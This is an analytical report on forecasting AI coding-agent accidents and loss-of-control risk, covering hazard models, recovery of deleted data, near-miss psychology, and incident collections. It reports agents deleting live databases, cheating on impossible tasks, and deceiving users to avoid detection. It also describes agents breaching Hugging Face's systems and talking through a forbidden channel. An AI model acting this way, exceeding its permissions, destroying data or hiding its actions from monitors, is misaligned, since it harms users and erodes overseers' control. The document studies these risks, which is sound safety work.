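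Some of the actions in the sample may also have been simulated, and long workflows with many actions are overrepresented. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, so it can't tell from its data how many irreversible actions a run contains or whether they come late in long runs. A provider that could link the calls could test which of the three rates is stable.

### Incidents relative to usage

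Insurers have tried to measure exposure for the whole industry. Trout and colleagues divide an index of incidents by an index of usage and find that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use. For example, if incidents doubled in a year while usage grew 4.5-fold, incidents per unit of usage would fall by 56%.

Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean a typical run has become safer. Suppose usage grew 4.5-fold because people started 1.5 times as many runs and each run used three times as much computing. Incidents per run would then have risen by a third. Spending has the same problem as a measure of usage. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but some of that growth may have come from longer runs, which cost more.

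In their appendix, they discuss biases in both indices and recalculate the ratio with one or two of the components left out. This tests whether a single odd data source drives the result, but it can't detect an error common to all the sources, such as a decline in the share of incidents that become public.

### What agents can do, how long they run and what people allow

People often use "longer tasks" to mean that an agent can complete harder tasks, that it runs for more hours, or that its user lets it act with fewer checks. These can change independently, and each affects the forecast differently.

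The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete is the task horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software-related tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

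The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

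Horizons seem to be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work.

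The 27 hours are how long a human would take, not how long the agent runs. In Claude Code, half of all turns (the agent's work between one prompt and the next) lasted less than about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's February study. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and newcomers used the tool differently. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, was nearly five hours of human working time.

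The study also measured how much freedom people give agents. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. But customers' agents had less supervision on harder tasks, with humans involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

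These permissions can change quickly. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Most of the agent accidents described earlier happened before the change, so a forecast based on them assumes a kind of supervision that many users no longer have.

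People are also running more agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions and on increasingly complex tasks. Concurrent sessions increase total exposure to accidents even if no single run gets longer, and they leave researchers less time to watch each run.

### How risk adds up over a run

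The hazard is the chance that an accident happens at the next step, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is h at every step, the chance of getting through T steps safely is (1 − h)^T, so

chance of an accident within T steps = 1 − (1 − h)^T

With a hazard of 1% per step, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. It grows less than tenfold because some of the longer runs have several accidents, and each run is counted only once. When accidents are rare, the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. With a hazard of one in a million, it is 0.004% over 40 steps and 0.04% over 400.

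The formula assumes that every run lasts T steps unless an accident ends it. Real agents also finish their tasks or give up. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats these endings as competitors. At each step, the agent may complete the task (with probability s), stop safely by declaring the task infeasible or asking a human (g), or do something outside its approved limits (e). Otherwise it continues. An agent can only do harm at a given step if the run has not ended before then. Adding up the chances over K steps gives

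F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K], where h = s + g + e

Bouke counts a run as ending in harm when the agent takes an action beyond what its operator allowed. The same mathematics applies to accidental deletions if we treat a run as over once the agent has accidentally deleted something.

In Bouke's example, an agent has 10 steps and never stops safely. If the chances of finishing and of doing harm are both 1% per step, the probability of harm is 0.0915, which Bouke gives as 0.092. If both are 10%, it is 0.446. Finishing and harm are equally likely in both cases, but the agent reaches one or the other sooner in the second. The ratio of finishing to harm is therefore not enough to forecast the risk over a limited number of steps.

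The table extends the example to more steps.

| Chance of harm per step | Steps allowed | Harm if nothing else ends the run | Harm if finishing is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 10% | 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The risk in the last column never exceeds e/h, which is 50% here, however many steps the agent has. Longer tasks raise this limit. In the invented example, agents make one accidental deletion per million actions, and runs average 40 actions, so s is about 1/40. The limit is then 40 deletions per million runs, the rate we started with. If tasks grow to an average of 400 actions, s falls to about 1/400 and the limit rises to 400 deletions per million runs, even though the chance of a deletion at each action hasn't changed.

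A company could lower the risk by capping the number of steps in each run. To keep the chance of a deletion below 1 in 10,000 in these longer runs, it would have to stop each one after 114 actions, when about three-quarters of them would still be unfinished. If people then restarted the unfinished runs, most of the risk would return. Bouke also warns that an agent may behave differently if it knows how many steps it has left, so hazards measured under one cap may not apply under another.

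Safe stopping matters most when an agent can't complete its task. The eventual risk of harm is then e/(e + g), where e is the chance of harm at each step and g is the chance of stopping safely. If e is 1%, raising g from 1% to 9% cuts the eventual risk from 50% to 10%. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which giving agents the option to abort lowered cheating from 54% to 9%. Cheating on a test differs from deleting a database, but PocketOS's agent could also have stopped when its login credential didn't work.

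If several agents act independently, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − F)^N. For five agents with Bouke's 9.1% risk each, it is 38%. A single agent given all 50 steps would have a 32% risk. Its risk is lower because its run ends when it finishes the task, whereas with five agents, the other four carry on after the first finishes. Agents that share a model and a server are unlikely to be independent. Depending on how their failures are related, the chance for five agents could be anywhere from 9% to 46%.

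### Whether the hazard is constant

These calculations assume that each step is as dangerous as the last. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Success would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%, and its horizon at 99% about a seventieth. An agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

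Nobody can check the last figure directly, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trend at 50% and 80%. Accidental deletions are probably much rarer than one failure in a hundred, so this expectation is an even weaker guide to them.

Later data don't fit a single constant hazard well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rose roughly steadily outside that range. Under a constant hazard with a half-life of 30 minutes, success would instead drop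 from 95% to 50% between 2 and 30 minutes.

OpenAI's experience with its own agents points the same way. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If a typical task in that group takes three hours, a constant hazard implies an 80% success rate on tasks of about 52 minutes. But Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes in early September. Agents may fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file or an unclear request. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible for such reasons, agents would never reach 80%, however short the tasks were.

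This evidence compares tasks of different lengths rather than following each run from beginning to end, and most of the failures were probably harmless. To find out whether accidents become more likely late in a run, researchers would need to know the step at which each one happened. Bouke describes two studies that estimated hazards step by step from tens of thousands of agent runs, although the event they measured was an agent claiming a reward too early. Bouke also cites research in which agents attempted more shortcuts with each round of feedback, so the hazard seems to rise for that behaviour, at least.

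The hazard can also rise because people get tired of checking. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point each saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This raised the hazard by only about 15%, because the share of dangerous commands that got through was already 83% early in a session and rose to 95%.

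A larger source of error is that long runs differ from short ones. They tend to involve more complex work, less supervision and perhaps access to more systems. A hazard estimated from many short, supervised sessions could therefore be wrong for long runs, even if it stays constant within each run. Forecasters should estimate separate hazards for short and long runs where they have enough data. Often they won't, because at one deletion per million actions, it takes about ten million actions in long runs to observe ten deletions.

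### Why recovery can become less likely

Longer runs can raise q as well as the number of deletions. Suppose a host keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway does, and the user discovers mistakes only when the run ends. If a run lasts 24 hours, even data that the agent deletes in the first minute is still recoverable at the end. If it lasts 72 hours, anything the agent deletes in the first 24 hours is gone by the time the user looks. When a deletion is equally likely at any moment of a run lasting L hours, with L above 48, the share that becomes permanent is

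q = (L − 48)/L

For a 72-hour run, q is one third. The table shows 10,000 runs of each length, with one accidental deletion per 10,000 hours of running.

| Length of run | Accidental deletions | Permanent losses | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| 72 hours | 72 | 24 | 33% |
| 144 hours | 144 | 96 | 67% |

Doubling the run length from 72 to 144 hours doubles the deletions but quadruples the losses, because each deletion is also twice as likely to be permanent. A company that had only ever used 24-hour runs could not have foreseen this from its record of 24 restored accidents and no losses. By the method behind the rule of three, it could be 95% confident that q was below 12%. That would be true of 24-hour runs, but q would be 33% from the first 72-hour runs.

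Some users will notice earlier, as when the agent deletes a live customer database and customers complain within minutes. The length of the run then hardly matters. The formula applies to data that nobody else is using, such as an archive or an old project. Even there, it can underestimate how many deletions become permanent, because users don't always check a run as soon as it ends. If a 24-hour run finishes on Friday at 6 p.m. and the user returns on Monday at 9 a.m., 63 hours have passed and every deletion is permanent.

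This is still a distant problem for most interactive coding, where turns of even an hour are rare, but it is more relevant to unattended agents. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company and Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning, well within 48 hours. A company that wants to run an agent for a week can keep q low by checking once a day for missing data, or by choosing a host that keeps deleted data for longer than the run plus the time until somebody checks.

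A long run may also weaken the barriers. The more files an agent reads, the more likely it is to find a credential that can delete the backups. In the earlier calculation with two backups, a 5% chance of such a shared failure gave a q of about 6%. If longer runs raised that chance to 15%, q would be about 16%. The 15% is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents find credentials they weren't meant to use.

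### Whether better agents offset longer tasks

The progress that lets agents take on longer tasks should also make them less accident-prone. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, the horizon can double only if the chance of failure per minute of work halves. If destructive mistakes became rarer at the same pace as other mistakes, an agent on tasks as long as its horizon would cause no more accidents per run than its predecessor did on tasks as long as its own, shorter horizon. Accidents per run would fall if people gave the new agent easier work. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail at 2.5% of one-hour tasks, compared with 50% for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

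People seem to use agents well below their limits. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang", and its own staff show one way the gap can shrink safely. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions provide some of the extra checks that longer tasks need if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic cautions that they may not.

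The assumption that destructive mistakes become rarer as fast as ordinary ones is doubtful, because reliability lags behind capability, as Trout and colleagues point out. If the average task grew tenfold in a year, as METR's time horizon does, the chance of an accidental deletion per action would have to fall by 90% to keep deletions per run the same. If that chance only halved, each run would have five times as many deletions.

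Better checking could provide some of the improvement. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers let through 86.4%, so a run under the check could contain nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. The check did as well late in a session as early on. Because it screens specifically for irreversible and destructive actions, it may lower q too.

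The check would probably work less well against the accidents described earlier. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, but the script that deleted 48,000 files looked like a routine clean-up of an old copy, and Grigorev had asked the agent behind the DataTalks.Club deletion to remove duplicates. A check can stop such a command only if it can detect that the target is wrong.

Real sessions showed a smaller difference. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. If runs became ten times longer and the accident rate per action fell 2.6-fold, each run would still have almost four times as many accidents. Anthropic made this comparison itself, users chose which mode to work in, and the system may flag harmless sessions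 more readily in one mode than in the other. The percentages are also per session, so if auto-mode sessions were longer, as Anthropic intends, the improvement per action was greater than 2.6-fold.

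## How recovered accidents change later risk

An accident can change the rate that forecasters want to extrapolate. After a deletion, the provider may repair the fault that allowed it, and the old rate is then too high. But if the data was recovered, its owner may decide deletions aren't so dangerous and take less care, and the old rate is then too low.

### What Railway and Replit changed

Railway changed its API within days of the PocketOS deletion. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), an agent had deleted a live database with an "account-scoped token", an access key that opens everything in a customer's account. The company responded by extending its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups. Narrower keys already existed, but Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose, and the company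 has promised to review the design.

Narrower keys would make deletions rarer, because an agent that found one could reach fewer databases, whereas the delay only lowers q.

The delay also covers only one way of deleting data. In May 2026, a Railway customer reported that a command run inside a live database had destroyed its tables (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS got. According to the pinned reply, Railway has safeguards against deleting a whole volume, but not against valid commands inside a database. No one in the thread mentions whether an agent ran the command.

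Replit's main repair was to keep agents away from live data. Before the accident in July 2025, its apps "used a single database for both development and live customer data", according to the company's announcement, which PulseAugur reproduces. Replit then gave each its own database. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the separation would "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack.

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes separate development and live databases as standard for new apps, so older apps may not have them. Even with separate databases, developers have to move changes from the development database to the live one, and Replit planned to let its agent help with that. According to Replit's documentation, the software flags changes that could remove data during this step, and developers can first test their app on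 an updated copy of the live database.

Replit also added a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss a project but not change it. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) lists another change from that month, which improved how the agent consults documentation before it answers. This could lower q if it stops the agent from telling users that a rollback is impossible, as it told Lemkin.

### Reliability growth

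Engineers model this kind of learning with reliability-growth curves. They run a product until it fails, fix the cause, run it again, and plot the number of failures against the total running time. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported that such plots often follow a power law:

N(t) = k × t^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t, and k sets the scale. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant. If β is below 1, the product is improving, and its current failure rate is β times its average rate so far.

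Suppose that 30 of the 40 deletions in the invented example happened in the first half of the million runs and 10 in the second half. The curve fits these counts if 0.5^β is 30/40, so β is about 0.42. The current rate is then about 17 deletions per million runs, below the average of 40. For next year's five million runs, the curve predicts 44 deletions, compared with 200 at the average rate. The prediction could be anywhere from 17 to 118, allowing for chance in how the 40 deletions fell between the two halves.

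The curve assumes that people will keep finding and fixing faults at the pace they have so far. This is less reasonable for agents than for a single product tested by one team that investigates every failure, because developers keep replacing the models agents use, and a new model can bring new faults. The curve would also fall if people reported fewer accidents, even if agents deleted as much as before.

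Not every accident leads to a repair. Railway left its delete command unchanged after antjanlaban lost a volume to it. It changed the command only after an agent used it in a widely publicized deletion. A forecaster who counts accidents as opportunities to learn should therefore expect more learning from well-publicized ones.

### Whose risk a repair reduces

A provider's repair lowers q only for its own customers. Suppose q is 10% everywhere, and a provider whose customers have a tenth of all accidental deletions cuts it to 1% for them. The average q falls only to 9.1%, because q stays at 10% for everyone who uses another provider. An estimate of q from the repaired provider's later records would be ten times too low for those other companies.

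Other people can still learn from a published accident. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what Railway would do about the PocketOS deletion. One person replied that they had added a second kind of backup after reading about it. Another took the accident as evidence of somebody else's mistake, replying that you should be fine as long as your access key isn't in "a random file like this guy did".

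### How a narrow escape changes people's choices

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports an experiment in which students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

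In further experiments, participants who had read about near misses chose a riskier option than those who hadn't. In one of these experiments, according to the supplement to Dillon and Tinsley, both groups saw the same introduction and failure data, but only one group saw a final paragraph about near misses. The difference in their choices therefore came from that paragraph.

A good outcome is some evidence of lower risk, so becoming more confident after one can be reasonable. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this explained people's confidence, but their results suggest that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

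A deletion can raise the expected rate of permanent losses even if the data is restored. Suppose a company expects its agent to delete a database once per 100,000 runs, and gives this estimate as much weight as 100,000 runs of experience. It also expects q, the chance that a deletion is permanent, to be 10%, and gives that estimate the weight of 20 earlier accidents. The agent then deletes one database in the next 10,000 runs, and the company restores it. The expected rate rises to 1.8 deletions per 100,000 runs, and q falls to 9.5%. The company should now expect 73% more permanent losses per run, because the rise in the deletion rate outweighs the small fall in q.

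Later studies found similar effects for natural disasters. In 2011 experiments described by Newswise, members of the public and risk experts who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than others, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

How a recovered accident affects later risk depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that "did not occur" took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that "almost happened" took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" near misses, because people take them as a sign that the system can cope, and the second kind "vulnerable"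 near misses, because people take them as a sign that the system is fragile.

Visible harm seems to make the second interpretation more likely. In an experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who read about no near miss or about one with obvious damage. The harmless near miss also made them more optimistic in general.

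Unlike near misses, restored accidents always do some harm, but the amount varies. Losing a customer database for three days should feel more like a near disaster than spending five minutes retrieving a folder from Dropbox. If the experiments' findings apply to restored accidents, quick recoveries are the most likely to reassure people. That reassurance is partly justified if the recovery was by design, but not if it was luck.

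### How well the near-miss effect holds up

Studies of people facing real hazards have found weaker effects. Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023), in *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, surveyed 241 people in and around Milan, where the river Seveso often floods. All of them read about the river's past floods. Half were also told that it had not overflowed during a recent storm that caused disasters nearby. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group rated the risk of flooding at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.47 for the others.

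The near miss had no significant direct effect on whether people intended to protect their homes or buy insurance. But Bogani and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which people who perceived less risk expected less damage and so planned fewer precautions. Some of this reassurance may have been reasonable, because a river that stays within its banks in an extreme storm is less likely to flood than people might have thought.

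Bogani and colleagues also disagree with Dillon about how near misses change people's thinking. Dillon believes that near misses make people fear the consequences less, without changing how likely they think the event is. In Milan, people's estimates of the likelihood fell, while their estimates of the damage did not differ significantly. Users who underestimate the damage an AI agent could do might neglect backups, and those who underestimate the likelihood of an accident might supervise the agent less.

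de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, studied a real near miss. They interviewed 871 people in Florida while the hurricane was approaching in 2019, and 255 of them again several months after it had missed the state. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. The other measures of perceived risk, including how likely people thought a flood was, did not change significantly. There was no comparison group, and people would probably worry less once any storm had passed.

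Evidence about people's actual behavior is even less worrying. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate when Hurricane Fran approached later that hurricane season.

Organisations can learn from near misses too, but selectively. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* summarises a study of airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after near misses of kinds already known to cause accidents, but may have missed the chance to learn from other kinds. By analogy, companies may now take the deletion of a live database seriously but ignore an agent that follows a link out of the folder it is supposed to clean up,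 until this causes a well-known loss.

### Whether recovery makes users trust agents more

The experiments suggest that some users will give an agent more freedom after getting their data back, but they don't test this. Anthropic's figures show that experienced users approve more actions automatically. But Anthropic grouped users by number of sessions, not by whether they had had an accident, so the trend could come entirely from people whose agents never deleted anything.

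The individual cases give mixed evidence on whether recoveries make people complacent. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS and Railway started working together on better tools, which suggests the recovery did not make them complacent. The customer whose tables were destroyed in May thought Railway's account of the PocketOS recovery had "arguably created the impression" of wider protection than customers have. This is the clearest sign of false reassurance, and it came from reading about someone else's recovery. But the customer doesn't say this was why they had no backup.

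A provider could test whether recovered accidents change later risk by comparing the permissions users give their agents before and after such an accident with those given by similar users who had no accident over the same period. It should also check whether the users who had accidents still make and test backups.

A moderate change in behaviour could cancel out a repair. If a new delay halves q, the share of deletions that end in loss, from 10% to 5%, but users feel safer and widen their agents' access until deletions double from 40 to 80, the number of losses stays at 4.

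### Splitting the record at a change

When a repair changes the risk, a forecaster should split the record at the date of the repair instead of pooling all the years. The table splits the 40 deletions this way, assuming that the repair came halfway through the million runs and that all 4 losses happened before it.

| Records used | Deletions | Deletions per million runs (95% interval) | Losses | q (95% interval) |
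|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 40 | 40 (29 to 54) | 4 | 10% (2.8% to 24%) |
| Before the change | 30 | 60 (40 to 86) | 4 | 13% (3.8% to 31%) |
| After the change | 10 | 20 (10 to 37) | 0 | 0% (0% to 26%) |

Using only the later records doubles the standard error of the deletion rate, from 16% to 32% of the estimate. That loss of precision is acceptable here because the pooled rate of 40 per million is twice the later rate. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of 10 or fewer of the 40 deletions falling in the second half would be about 1 in 900. At the later rate, next year's five million runs would lead to about 100 deletions, which is half the pooled forecast but more than twice the 44 predicted by the growth curve, which assumes that further repairs will follow.

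The split works much less well for q. There were no losses among the 10 deletions after the change, but if q had stayed the same, all 4 losses would still have fallen among the first 30 deletions about 30% of the time. With so few later deletions, q could be as high as 26%. A company that wants to know whether the repair worked would learn more from drills.

The result also depends on the exposure, which here is the number of runs before and after the change. If 750,000 of the million runs came before it, the rate was 40 per million both before and after, and the drop from 30 deletions to 10 shows no improvement. Forecasters should take the date of the change from a source such as the provider's changelog, because if they look for the date that gives the biggest drop, they will often find a drop by chance.

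Splitting the record at a repair isn't worthwhile if the repair changes the accident rate only slightly. If a repair halfway through the record cuts the rate from 42 to 38 per million, the pooled rate is only about 5% too high, but using just the later half raises the standard error from 16% to about 23%. Splitting at every software update would leave almost no data in each period.

A forecaster can keep more usable data by splitting the records only for the factor that a repair affects. For example, they can still pool records from before and after Railway's delay to estimate how often agents delete volumes. They need a new estimate only of q for volumes deleted through the API. Replit's separate databases mainly affect how often agents damage live data, so the deletion rate needs separate estimates from before and after that change. Changes in users' habits are harder to handle because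 they happen gradually and don't appear in any changelog. A forecaster would have to track permissions and backup tests directly, and re-estimate both factors if these change.

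## Whether everyday accidents say anything about loss of control

AI agents have often exceeded the limits people set for them, but in every known case people kept control or regained it. Forecasters therefore have no known permanent loss of control to count. Can these events help them estimate the chance of one?

### An outcome with no observed cases

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for cases in which people can't reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member panel.

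The definition doesn't specify how long a loss of control must last. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Arguably, OpenAI had lost control of the agents during those days, but people later stopped them. The loss would have been lasting if people had tried to stop the agents and failed.

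An event is contained if an agent exceeds its limits but people keep or regain control. Contained events correspond to restored accidents, and permanent losses of control to unrecovered losses. The counterpart of q is the chance that people permanently lose control of an agent that has exceeded its limits.

Companies can measure q for deletions with drills, but a full drill for loss of control would require an agent that might be able to resist being shut down, and a failed drill could be the disaster itself. Without drills or observed losses of control, the record can only be used to set an upper bound on q. If 20 contained events were independent tests with the same q, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 14%. That is too high to be reassuring, and the events are unlikely to be independent tests.

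### Two collections of contained events

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It contained 44 in June 2026. METR began collecting them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR adds incidents as it finds them, but there seems to be no later published count. The Decoder still gave the report's figure of 44 after the Hugging Face breach.

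Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests of what agents can do, 24 from public documents and 2 from anonymous companies. METR picked the 18 as the most interesting of a larger number of cheating attempts, so they aren't a random sample. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. This may only be because Anthropic discloses more than other companies.

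METR rates each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, although seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself.

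In 25 of the incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that did either might have gone undetected and so not be among the incidents. METR warns that it can't rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch. The worst failures of control could be the hardest to find, unlike very large data losses, which are hard to hide.

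The second collection is Bouke's audit of 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026. Bouke counts all the incidents from METR's risk report as one, so the two collections' totals can't be added together. Only one of the 22, the deletion of a live database in July 2025 (apparently the Replit accident), happened in ordinary use. The others happened in evaluations, training or internal tests.

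In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the agent to have an effect outside its limits. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test. People usually write incident reports after something has gone wrong and seldom record the attempts that the environment blocked, so these counts don't show that limits fail 91% of the time.

Bouke therefore separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its limits from the chance that the environment allows it. In one study the audit cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment blocked half of the runs with an attempt. In another, a model made attempts in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in only three. The two models made attempts at similar rates, but the second environment blocked a much larger share of them.

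Such figures are rare. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 26 treat stopping safely as a separate outcome. In 79, an agent that runs out of steps counts as having failed. No evaluation records everything needed to estimate the full competing-hazards process described earlier.

Incident counts are also unreliable. The OECD's monitor has at least two more entries for the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone counting entries would count this one breach at least three times.

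### The case for treating them as precursors

On its page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel describes the Hugging Face breach as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a possible route to loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if its goal was misaligned, it was capable enough to pursue that goal and nothing around it stood in the way. He thinks all three conditions were present in this breach. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology also matches the breach to indicators of loss of control, including acquiring resources without authorisation.

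Nuclear analysts would call such an event a precursor, but to score it they would also need to know how likely the remaining barriers are to fail. The table divides the path to a lasting loss of control into four steps.

| Step | Did it happen in the Hugging Face breach? | Evidence on how often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attempts something outside its limits | Yes | Evaluations that record blocked attempts |
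| The environment allows it | Yes | The same evaluations |
| Nobody notices in time to prevent harm | Yes | Detection dates in some incident reports |
| The agent withstands a serious effort to stop it | No | None |

A nuclear analyst can use tests of similar pumps to estimate the chance that an emergency pump fails. No comparable tests exist for the last step, and the panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

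Contained events can help identify causes even without a score. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through a channel they weren't supposed to use. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The ratio doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the behaviour, since unsolved tasks may differ in other ways, but OpenAI also names impossible tasks as a cause. Developers don't need to know the chance of a lasting loss to remove such tasks or give agents a way to report that a task is impossible.

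### The case against

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the breach was a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They say the system did what its developers had built it to do, because the developers gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the rules weak, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They also object to language that attributes motives to agents, and say that holding companies liable is a better response than worrying about a contested catastrophe.

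This is a good argument for holding OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't show that the breach is uninformative. Precursors can have ordinary causes, such as a stuck valve or a broken pump. The panel itself says that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and if companies neglect security around today's agents, they may also neglect it around agents that are harder to stop.

A stronger objection to using everyday accidents is that they have different causes from loss of control. The agent at DataTalks.Club deleted the live platform because it treated everything on a list as a duplicate. More capable agents should make fewer mistakes like this, but the UN panel points out that they can also be better at finding loopholes and concealing what they do. Accidental deletions could therefore become rarer while the risk of losing control rises, and a forecast based on the deletions would fall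 when it should rise.

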